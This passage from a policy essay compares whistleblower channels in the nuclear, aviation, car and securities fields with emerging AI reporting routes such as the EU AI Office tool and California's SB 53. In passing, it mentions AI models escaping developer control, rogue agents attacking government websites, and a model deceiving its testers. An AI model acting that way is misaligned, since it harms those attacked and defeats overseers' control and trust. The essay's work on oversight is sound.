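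Section 211 was in force throughout, but it did not spare Galatis those four years. The plant's licence helped him more. Engineers could have argued indefinitely about whether the pool would ever boil, and DeBarba may have been right that it wouldn't, but anyone could see that 23 million exceeded the licensed 8 million. An AI researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release seldom has a figure like that to cite.

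### How the NRC handles reports today

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received 261 allegations in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. Each typically contained one to three concerns. Over five years, the NRC confirmed about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other uses of nuclear material. Those rates are respectable, given that many workers see only part of a problem. The NRC does not pay for information, so the rates also suggest that people report useful information without a reward.

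Retaliation is harder to confirm. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the discrimination complaints it received in 2024, though most of those that warranted an investigation were still open. About a quarter of the complaints that made a plausible initial case had closed. In 83% of those, the worker had withdrawn after the NRC offered mediation or an investigation. The report does not explain why, but some workers may have settled privately and others may have given up.

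The NRC also uses reports to find workplaces where people are afraid to raise concerns. It compares the number of allegations from people at each site with the median for all operating reactor sites, adjusting for workforce size. Two sites stood out in 2024. At Saint Lucie in Florida, allegations rose from 4 to 20. An assessor's team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. At Quad Cities in Illinois, allegations rose from 3 to 11, but inspectors interviewed 179 people and judged the environment for raising concerns adequate.

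No one could have distinguished the two sites by the counts alone. Interviews can also uncover fear at a site that produces few reports, if the regulator thinks to visit it.

The NRC publishes counts of allegations by site and updates them monthly. It leaves out most small companies because their managers could more easily work out who made a report. An AI authority could likewise publish a count for each large developer but not for individual teams.

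### Barnett's complaint against Boeing

AIR21, the aviation law whose procedures S. 1792 adopts, protects workers who report violations of air safety rules to their employer or the government. Safety reports go to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and can fine manufacturers, while the Labor Department handles retaliation complaints.

John Barnett was a quality manager at the South Carolina factory where Boeing assembles the 787. He said the factory had lost track of defective parts, that some had ended up in aircraft, and that workers had left sharp metal shavings near flight-control wiring. Boeing denied that its aircraft were unsafe. In a 2017 review, the FAA found that the factory could not locate at least 53 parts that failed to meet specifications, which supported part of Barnett's account. The FAA told Boeing to correct the problem.

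Barnett filed his AIR21 complaint in January 2017, alleging that managers had disparaged him and blocked his career because of his reports. He retired soon afterwards. The Labor Department took about four years to investigate and then dismissed the complaint. He appealed to one of the department's administrative law judges, who scheduled a hearing for June 2024. Barnett died by suicide that March, while he was in Charleston giving evidence for the case. By then, more than seven years after he complained, no judge had ruled on whether Boeing had retaliated. His family sued Boeing over his death and settled in 2025.

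The Labor Department was deciding only how Boeing had treated Barnett, so the dismissal does not show that his safety concerns were wrong. The law gives the department 60 days to investigate an aviation complaint but does not let the worker move the case to federal court if the department misses that deadline. S. 1792 would allow that after 180 days, so under its terms Barnett could have sued in the summer of 2017. A lawsuit might also have taken years and cost him more, but he would not have had to wait for an investigator to finish.

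### Why pilots report to NASA

Aviation has another reporting system, mainly for honest mistakes. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report their own errors, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports the following year. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, mostly from pilots.

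Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude.

1. The pilot sends NASA a report within ten days. NASA's analysts may telephone to ask for details.
2. The analysts remove names and other identifying facts. They return the part of the form that carries the pilot's name, which serves as proof of the report.
3. NASA adds the anonymous account to a public database and warns the FAA and the industry about urgent hazards.
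4. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it can still record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, so long as the mistake was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years.

One such report may seem trivial, but 50 about the same runway might reveal a confusing sign.

This system would have been of little use to Barnett, who needed someone to inspect a particular factory. NASA cannot inspect factories or order repairs. Removing the details that identify a pilot can also remove those that identify an employer. The immunity excludes deliberate violations and covers only penalties from the FAA, while whistleblowers usually fear punishment by their employer.

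AI developers make honest mistakes too. An evaluator may test the wrong version of a model, or an engineer may accidentally switch off a monitor overnight. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harmful events involving AI models already in use, and a confidential system could also collect reports of near misses that outsiders never see. It could help with the missing bioweapon test if the evaluator had forgotten to run it, but if a manager had knowingly approved the launch without the test, the engineer would need an authority that could demand the records.

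NASA's system also relies on conditions that AI lacks. AI engineers hold no licences, so a regulator cannot offer to waive a suspension in return for a report. Lawmakers could instead bar companies from disciplining staff for honest mistakes they report promptly. Anonymity would be harder to protect, because thousands of pilots may fly a given route but only a handful of companies train frontier models. A public account of an unusual failure could identify the developer, and perhaps the team.

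### The $24 million award to a Hyundai engineer

A 2012 law forbids car companies to retaliate against workers who report safety defects. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and can order recalls. A 2015 law lets it pay whistleblowers up to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, told NHTSA in 2016 that the company was failing to deal with a design flaw in its Theta II engines. Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021) cites his lawyers as saying that the flaw made engines seize up and catch fire. In November 2020 Hyundai and its sister company Kia settled with NHTSA, which had concluded that they recalled over 1.6 million vehicles too late and gave it inaccurate information about the defects.

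A year later, NHTSA made its first whistleblower award, to Kim, about five years after his report. NHTSA said the award was more than $24 million, the maximum share, and his lawyers at Constantine Cannon gave the figure as $24.3 million. The penalties totaled $210 million, but the government had collected only $81 million in cash. The companies had to spend some of the rest on safety improvements and would owe the remainder only if they broke the agreement. Kim therefore received 30% of the cash but less than 12% of the total penalties. Any AI reward scheme that pays a share of the money collected would have the same gap.

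NHTSA paid Kim before finishing the programme's detailed rules, which took until December 2024, nine years after Congress passed the law. An engineer deciding whether to report in 2016 could not have counted on NHTSA paying without those rules.

The case was easier to prove because car makers must tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. Investigators could compare the date the companies learned of the defect with the date of the recall, and did not have to show that the defect had killed anyone. California's SB 53 similarly requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. An employee with dated internal messages could show that a company had missed the deadline, but only for the short list of incidents the law covers.

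### What happens to retaliation complaints

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, investigates retaliation under section 211, AIR21 and more than 20 other laws. An investigator asks the employer for its side, lets the worker reply, and may interview witnesses before deciding. The table totals OSHA's published outcomes from October 2017 to September 2023.

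| | Decided | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Moved to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All laws | 19,003 | 203 (1%) | 4,570 (24%) | 10,808 (57%) | 3,097 (16%) | 325 (2%) |
| Nuclear | 159 | 2 (1%) | 43 (27%) | 91 (57%) | 17 (11%) | 6 (4%) |
| Aviation | 484 | 13 (3%) | 81 (17%) | 330 (68%) | 60 (12%) | 0 |
| Cars | 33 | 0 | 8 (24%) | 18 (55%) | 3 (9%) | 4 (12%) |

The 1% figure makes the law look weaker than it is. Employers that expect to lose have good reason to settle before OSHA rules, so about a quarter of workers get something. The figures don't show how much, and a settlement could range from a few weeks' pay to a large sum. They also leave out cases where fear of a complaint stopped an employer from retaliating, and deterring retaliation is the law's main purpose.

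The dismissals also don't prove that most complaints were weak. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020) examined 75 investigations, all but one from a single region. In 40 of them, investigators made errors in finding or contacting witnesses. The auditors could not tell whether better work would have changed the results, because nobody knew what the missing witnesses would have said.

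OSHA has 30, 60 or 90 days to decide a case, depending on the law, but in that region it missed the deadline in 88% of the sampled cases, by an average of 634 days. A former investigator who had complained about the office picked 15 of the 75 sampled cases, and these were slower than the rest. Without those 15, the late cases still overran by about 580 days on average. Whistleblower Network News' *OIG Clears OSHA Office of Misconduct But Documents Major Problems* notes that the region includes California. Most frontier AI staff would therefore probably have had to file their complaints there.

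The national record was better but still poor. Between 2012 and 2014, 72% of investigations missed their deadline, by 163 days on average. In early 2020 an investigation took 279 days on average, according to Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit*. OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* reported that the average age of its open cases fell from 187 days in 2024 to 151 in 2025. Those cases were not yet finished, so a worker should expect to wait longer than 151 days.

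OSHA's whistleblower programme has also shrunk, from 145 employees in 2023 to about 114 now, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. It accepted 3,352 complaints for investigation in 2025, or about 29 per employee. The proposed budget would move 38 of those employees to a new Office of Civil Rights, which would take over the nuclear, aviation and car laws. OSHA argues that it could then concentrate on ordinary workplace safety. The new office would get a third of the staff and about 30% of the complaints, so the move alone would do little to reduce the workload per employee.

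Nuclear workers' complaints led to about 27 decisions a year in this period. Complaints from workers at frontier AI developers might lead to no more than that, and a few investigators who understood AI could handle them. But S. 1792 covers every employer that uses AI, including banks and hospitals, so without a dedicated team, a safety researcher's case could wait behind many others.

### What these industries have that AI lacks

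| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Cars | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technical standard to measure a report against | Limits in each plant's licence | Approved designs and manufacturing rules | Federal safety standards and a deadline for reporting defects | Mainly the company's own published framework |
| An inspector able to check it | NRC inspectors stationed at reactors | FAA inspectors, though manufacturers do many checks themselves | NHTSA investigators, who can demand records | No permanent inspectors; outside evaluators come by invitation |
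| A licence or penalty at stake | Licence and fines | Certificates and fines | Fines and recalls, but no operating licence | No licence; up to $1 million per violation in California |
| Another employer to go to | Few, often in another state | Several airlines, but few makers of large aircraft | Several car makers and many suppliers | Few frontier developers, but many other technology jobs |

AI staff probably have the strongest position on the last row. A machine-learning engineer can work in almost any industry, whereas Del Core's skills were of little use outside a nuclear plant. Safety researchers have less choice, because only a few companies have the models they most want to study.

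The older industries do better in the other rows. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), the NRC took 71 escalated (more serious) enforcement actions in 2025. A nuclear worker who reports a violation knows that the regulator regularly acts on violations. AI also has a scientific problem that legislation can't fix quickly. Bommasani and colleagues point out that there is no rigorous science of AI evaluation yet, so even a well-staffed agency would struggle to set a limit as clear as the one for the Millstone pool.

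### What a new AI law could copy

Congress could adopt several useful features of these systems without a technical standard for AI. It could let an authority fine a company for retaliation even if the worker has not brought a case, as the NRC can. It could also require the authority to publish the number of reports about each large developer, and let it interview staff when there are signs that they are afraid to speak up. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, such an authority could have interviewed their remaining colleagues in confidence. If it had found widespread fear, it could have ordered the company to accept outside oversight of its internal reporting channel, as the NRC did at Millstone.

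Other features would work only with more regulation. Inspectors stationed at a developer would need rules to check compliance with. A reward as large as Kim's would require penalties far above SB 53's maximum. Regulators could threaten to withdraw a developer's permission to operate, the threat that mattered most at Millstone, only if Congress created a licence for training or releasing advanced models.

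The safety frameworks that SB 53 makes binding are a partial substitute, since an engineer can point to a written promise much as Galatis could point to the safety analysis. But Northeast needed the NRC's permission to change the limits in its licence, while an AI developer can rewrite its own framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer could therefore drop a test it no longer wanted to run, and an employee who objected afterwards would have no broken promise to report.

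## Whether the authority that receives reports can be trusted to act

An employee with a legal right to report may still see no point in using it. Before writing to an authority, the engineer who finds that the bioweapon test is missing has to believe that officials will protect the engineer's identity, understand why the test mattered and act on the report. Someone who doubts this may keep quiet or go to a journalist instead.

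Ganz and Koch say the primary deterrent to whistleblowing is the expectation that nothing will happen. In at least 12 of Beri and Baker's 30 famous cases (40%), the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on the report. In five cases the whistleblower had no such doubt, and the other 13 had too little evidence to classify, so the true share could be as high as 83%. Fear of retaliation was about equally common. All 30 people reported anyway, so these figures don't measure how many others stayed silent because they doubted anyone would act.

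### What AI staff expect from government

In 2025 AIWI surveyed people who work at frontier AI companies. It sent its contacts anonymous links, a separate one for each company, and later invited responses publicly. Karl Koch gave the main results in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*:

- Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.
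- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether something was a serious risk.
- More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- 55% did not know that their company had a whistleblowing policy, although the company said it had one.

One respondent would not try to contact the government without knowing which person or agency to approach.

The unanimous answer about government is hard to interpret. Ganz and Koch cite it in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* without saying how many people responded. AIWI recruited respondents partly through its own network, which probably includes many people who already worry about these problems. If it had chosen them at random, even ten unanimous answers would suggest that at least three-quarters of staff felt the same way.

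A survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University may provide firmer evidence. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks about possible concerns, how people evaluate them, barriers to speaking up and reporting channels. AIWI includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer, to keep out impostors without asking for names. AIWI plans to publish a report.

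Some insiders have already chosen the press. AIWI has documented six cases in which AI insiders spoke out under their own names and 16 in which they did so anonymously. It says that anonymous reports through journalists are now far more common than public ones. Confidential reports to regulators normally leave no public trace, so this doesn't show that insiders prefer journalists to officials.

### The EU's reporting tool

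The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, opened a whistleblowing channel in November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) describes it as the world's first specifically for AI. Employees, contractors, suppliers and others with a professional connection to an AI provider can use it, wherever they live.

1. The engineer submits a report through a secure website, in any official EU language and without giving a name. Documents can be attached.
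2. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days. Within 14 working days it says whether it has authority over the case.
3. It reports back on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that the engineer can answer follow-up questions anonymously through the same website. According to AIWI, only three staff members receive the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying details with anyone else. AIWI advised the AI Office on these policies, so it isn't neutral. It also acknowledges that it can't verify how well they work in practice.

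At first, confidentiality was the main protection. The EU's ban on retaliation would cover reports about breaches of the AI Act only from 2 August 2026, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). The Digital Omnibus amended the act in July and postponed some other duties, but the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte writes in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that the act's general starting date of 2 August did not change, so the protection should have begun on time. The AI Office started enforcing the act on the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

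The missing bioweapon test could well be a breach of EU law. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of the most advanced models on the EU market to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. It is less clear whether the law protects someone who reports a danger from a model that a company uses only internally, as the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu points out.

The AI Office can put real pressure on a company. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended AI Act lets it inspect premises, demand explanations and order a company to preserve documents. These powers cover products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. The AI Office can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. For a company with annual revenue of $5 billion, that is up to about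 $685,000 a day, so two days of delay could cost more than SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation.

A whistleblower needs to choose the right form. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the AI Office also takes complaints from the public and from businesses that build products on other companies' models. Those two routes require the sender's name, and a company accused by one of these businesses can get access to the file.

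The tool is riskier for Americans. The EU's ban on retaliation covers only people whose employment contracts are under EU law. AIWI suggests that some American staff could get protection through the SEC if their company has misled its shareholders, but they would have to follow a separate procedure. The whistleblower exemption in American trade secrets law also does not mention foreign officials. An engineer in San Francisco could probably tell the AI Office that a test was missing without revealing a trade secret, but should see a lawyer before attaching any documents.

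### California, Congress and federal agencies

In California, the attorney general is the main recipient of reports, both from safety staff about catastrophic risks and from any employee about violations of the law. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires from companies. Employees can report violations there too, but SB 53 does not protect a safety researcher who reports a danger to that office when no law has been broken.

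The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several weaknesses in this arrangement. The law does not require either office to accept anonymous reports or keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. A researcher could therefore be legally protected when reporting a catastrophic risk, but the official who receives the report may lack the power to act on it.

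Ganz and Koch write that California's government has barely any knowledge of AI, although the attorney general's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert. They hope SB 53 will force the state to learn about AI, because officials who receive a report that a model has escaped its developer's control will have to work out what that means and whether it is true.

SB 53 also protects reports to a "federal authority", but LawAI points out that no federal agency has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The SEC can act if a company has misled investors, and the Commerce Department can act on illegal chip exports. The department also has a centre that tests AI models, but it relies on voluntary agreements and can't order a company to delay a release.

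It is uncertain whether Congress counts as a federal authority. Section 1102.5 protects employees who give information about a violation to a public body conducting an investigation, so answering questions from a congressional committee is probably safer than writing to a senator unprompted. S. 1792 would remove the doubt by naming members and committees of Congress.

| Recipient | Could it act on the missing bioweapon test? | Main weakness |
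|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, if the model is on the EU market | Most American staff have no EU protection from retaliation |
| California attorney general | Yes, if the developer promised the test in its safety framework | Unclear mandate when no law has been broken |
| California Office of Emergency Services | It could refer the case | No clear power over the company |
| SEC | Only if the company misled investors | Does not regulate AI safety |
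| Congress | A committee could demand records and hold hearings | Cannot fine the company |

Staff will find little information about how these authorities have treated earlier reports. On the page about its tool, the Commission does not say how many reports it has received. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised information about whistleblower reports every year, but only from 2027.

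### How many tips an office can read

The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024, and 47 people received awards. That ratio, about one recipient for every 530 tips, understates the share of tips that were useful. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips, according to the SEC, and without them the ratio is closer to one in 230. Awards also arrive years after the tips that earned them, and many useful tips never qualify for one.

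The workload is still heavy. Beri and Baker cite critics who say that only 30 to 50 people sort the tips. That would be at least 500 tips per person each year, or around 220 excluding the two prolific senders. Rants and technical reports look much the same in a queue, but an experienced reviewer can dismiss a rant in a minute and may need days to understand a technical report with 60 pages of attachments.

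An AI authority will probably receive far fewer serious reports. Koch estimates that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to notice the gravest problems, and thinks perhaps dozens will have to decide whether to report one. Their reports could still get lost among messages from the public.

Suppose a hotline receives 2,000 messages a year, 20 of them from insiders who have found a real problem. Reviewers pass on 18 of the 20, but also 5% of the other 1,980, which is 99 messages. Investigators then have 117 cases, of which only 15% are genuine. If people first had to answer a few questions that only insiders could answer, as in AIWI's survey, this might screen out nine-tenths of the irrelevant messages. Investigators would then have about 28 cases, nearly two-thirds of them genuine. Some insiders would fail the questions, so someone should still skim the rejected messages.

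### The warnings about Bernard Madoff

The SEC can also fail when it does read a tip. Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, ran a huge Ponzi scheme, paying older investors with money from newer ones. Harry Markopolos worked for a Boston investment firm that wanted to copy Madoff's strategy. He concluded that the reported returns were impossible, partly because Madoff would have had to trade more options than existed. Markopolos warned the SEC five times between 2000 and 2008. His 2005 submission, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs.

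The fraud came to light only when Madoff confessed in December 2008. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992, including those from Markopolos, and had conducted three examinations and two investigations. SEC staff caught Madoff in contradictions but accepted his explanations. They never properly checked with an independent third party whether his trades had taken place, which would have exposed the fraud.

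The inspector general found no evidence that anyone at the SEC had been bribed or had an improper connection that influenced the work. The staff who handled the 2005 submission were inexperienced and sceptical of Markopolos from the beginning. They spent most of their time on whether Madoff should have registered as an investment adviser, a question they knew how to answer. At one point, teams in Washington and New York were both examining Madoff, and neither knew about the other until he mentioned it.

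Officials who don't understand AI could make a similar mistake with the engineer's report. They might check that the developer has published a safety framework and that its summary mentions a bioweapon test, then close the case. To learn whether anyone ran the test on the new model, they would have to ask for the raw results and know what those should look like.

The Madoff case was in some ways easier to investigate than many AI cases will be, because one phone call could have settled whether the trades existed. There is no comparably simple way to determine whether a model is too dangerous to release, so an authority could investigate competently and still leave the whistleblower feeling ignored.

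### Governments that may not want to hear

An authority that understands a report may still have reasons not to act on it. Its government may use the company's models, want the company to stay ahead of China, or have promised to let the industry regulate itself. The White House accord of September 2026, for example, relies on voluntary commitments from AI companies. An official who confirmed that a company had broken a commitment would embarrass the company and the government.

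Competition with China has already affected legislation. According to Baker and colleagues, technology lobbyists seem to have reversed a push for regulation in Congress by arguing that strict safety rules would give away America's lead. Senior legislators from both parties later opposed prominent safety proposals, and China also retreated from stricter rules.

But the same government may welcome some reports. If an engineer reveals that thieves could easily copy a model, fixing the problem helps the country keep its lead. Officials also have their own systems to protect. Koch and his two co-authors write that rogue OpenAI agents have attacked the websites of US government agencies. The conflict of interest is strongest when the only remedy is to delay or withdraw a model.

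One reply is to let employees choose among several recipients. If a valid report went to three authorities that each had a 40% chance of acting on it, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would act would be 78%. Three federal agencies that answer to the same president would not decide independently. California's attorney general, the EU AI Office and a congressional committee are closer to independent because they answer to different voters and institutions.

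Sending a report to several places has its own risks, because each extra copy could leak and authorities may rely on each other too much. Later SEC staff, for example, were reassured that earlier examinations of Madoff had found no fraud. It would be safer to send the full report to one authority and a short summary to another, which could ask after a few months what had happened.

Legislators are a useful second recipient because they can publicise a problem and change the law. Some also belong to the opposition and have less reason to protect the government's policy. But individual members can't compel a company to answer, and a committee usually needs its majority's support to issue a subpoena. Koch and his co-authors report that members of Congress asked OpenAI about other incidents and the company refused to tell them. Reporting to legislators also helps little if they already know about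 the problem and accept it, which is partly why Snowden distrusted official channels.

### What a better channel would cost

Most of the published proposals for improving these channels are compatible with each other. They address different failures, and none is free.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Officials misunderstand the report | High salaries and ties to AI companies |
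| Secure, anonymous website | The employer identifies the whistleblower | More junk, and claims that are harder to check |
| Deadlines | Reports disappear without an answer | Officials may close difficult cases too quickly |
| Published statistics | Staff assume that nobody acts | Small numbers could expose someone |
| Independent advice | People can't tell whether a concern is serious | Delay, and another person who knows |
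| Dedicated hotline | People don't know where to go | A new office, which also needs legal powers |

Technical staff are probably the authority's largest expense. Ten specialists paid $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, and the ordinary federal pay scale stops at roughly half that salary. An authority could keep a smaller permanent team and call in outside experts for difficult cases, as the EU AI Office may do. But many of those experts used to work for the AI companies or hope to work with them in future. The authority should ask about such ties before showing an expert a report, and remove details that could identify the whistleblower.

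A secure website costs much less, but encryption can't protect a source's identity if only that person could have known the information. If the engineer is the only person who searched for the missing results that week, a request for those results may reveal who complained. To avoid this, investigators could ask for the records of several tests at once, or present the request as a routine check. This takes more work and would be easier for an authority that regularly inspects developers.

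The EU's deadlines are good for reassuring whistleblowers but too slow for an urgent danger. Koch recalled that METR had about four weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 before its launch in 2025. An employee who reported a problem at the start of such a period might not get substantive feedback until two months after the launch. SB 53 gives companies 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An authority could set itself the same deadline for deciding whether a whistleblower's report is urgent.

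Deadlines also need a consequence, because OSHA's experience suggests that an overworked agency will miss them. If an authority missed its deadline, the whistleblower could gain the right to take the report to a second authority and keep the same legal protection. That would cost little and give officials a reason to answer.

Ganz and Koch recommend publishing the number of reports, their outcomes and how long they took. The outcomes matter most, because employees would have a reason to use an office that had investigated 12 reports and made companies fix problems in five. Announcing only that it had received 40 reports would show just that people knew how to submit them. With so few reports, the office should publish annual totals for the whole industry and wait before describing any single case.

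### Advice before a report

About half of AIWI's respondents doubted their own judgement of risks, and better officials would not help them decide whether to report. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, had this problem when he tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. He thought the testing project was too small and the early safety measures did not work. He consulted friends in AI safety and then took his concerns to the board. He says the company removed him from the project for going to the board.

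AIWI's Third Opinion service is for people in this position. An insider contacts AIWI through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from, and asks a question that reveals nothing confidential and doesn't have to name the employer. AIWI and the insider agree on independent experts, who then answer the question. The engineer might ask how much a small change to a model can alter its score on a bioweapon test. If the experts said that small changes often matter a lot, the engineer would have better reason to think that last year's score couldn't replace a new test.

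Questions to the service that are vague enough to be safe may be too vague to get a useful answer. Experts may also guess which company is involved, because there are so few. Insiders can tell a lawyer more, because those conversations are normally privileged. AIWI can put insiders in touch with organisations that provide free legal help, such as The Signals Network and the Government Accountability Project.

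The official advisers that Beri and Baker propose could give written answers, and these might be valuable evidence in a retaliation case. But some people will not want to approach the government until they have decided to report, and may suspect that an official adviser will start an investigation without their consent. Public funding for independent advisers would avoid this problem, as long as the government did not choose the cases or see the questions.

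### A dedicated hotline

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, propose a secure government hotline or office specifically for AI whistleblowers. They argue that without one, there may be no one clearly responsible for assessing a report, sharing it with the right people and acting on it. Companies would benefit too, because a secure office is less likely to leak their trade secrets to competitors.

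California's attorney general already runs a general whistleblower hotline and refers calls to whichever authority seems appropriate. That works for complaints about unpaid wages, where the right authority is obvious. It is less clear who should receive a report that an AI model deceives its testers, so the report could end up with an office that has no power to act on it.

A specialised hotline could stay responsible for a case after referring it to other agencies and find out what each one did. The state could start with a few trained people in the attorney general's office, which already has lawyers and can issue subpoenas. They would still need legal authority to act on dangers that violate no rule. Without it, the hotline could promise a safety researcher a prompt, confidential and well-informed reply, but might have to tell them that the state could not intervene.
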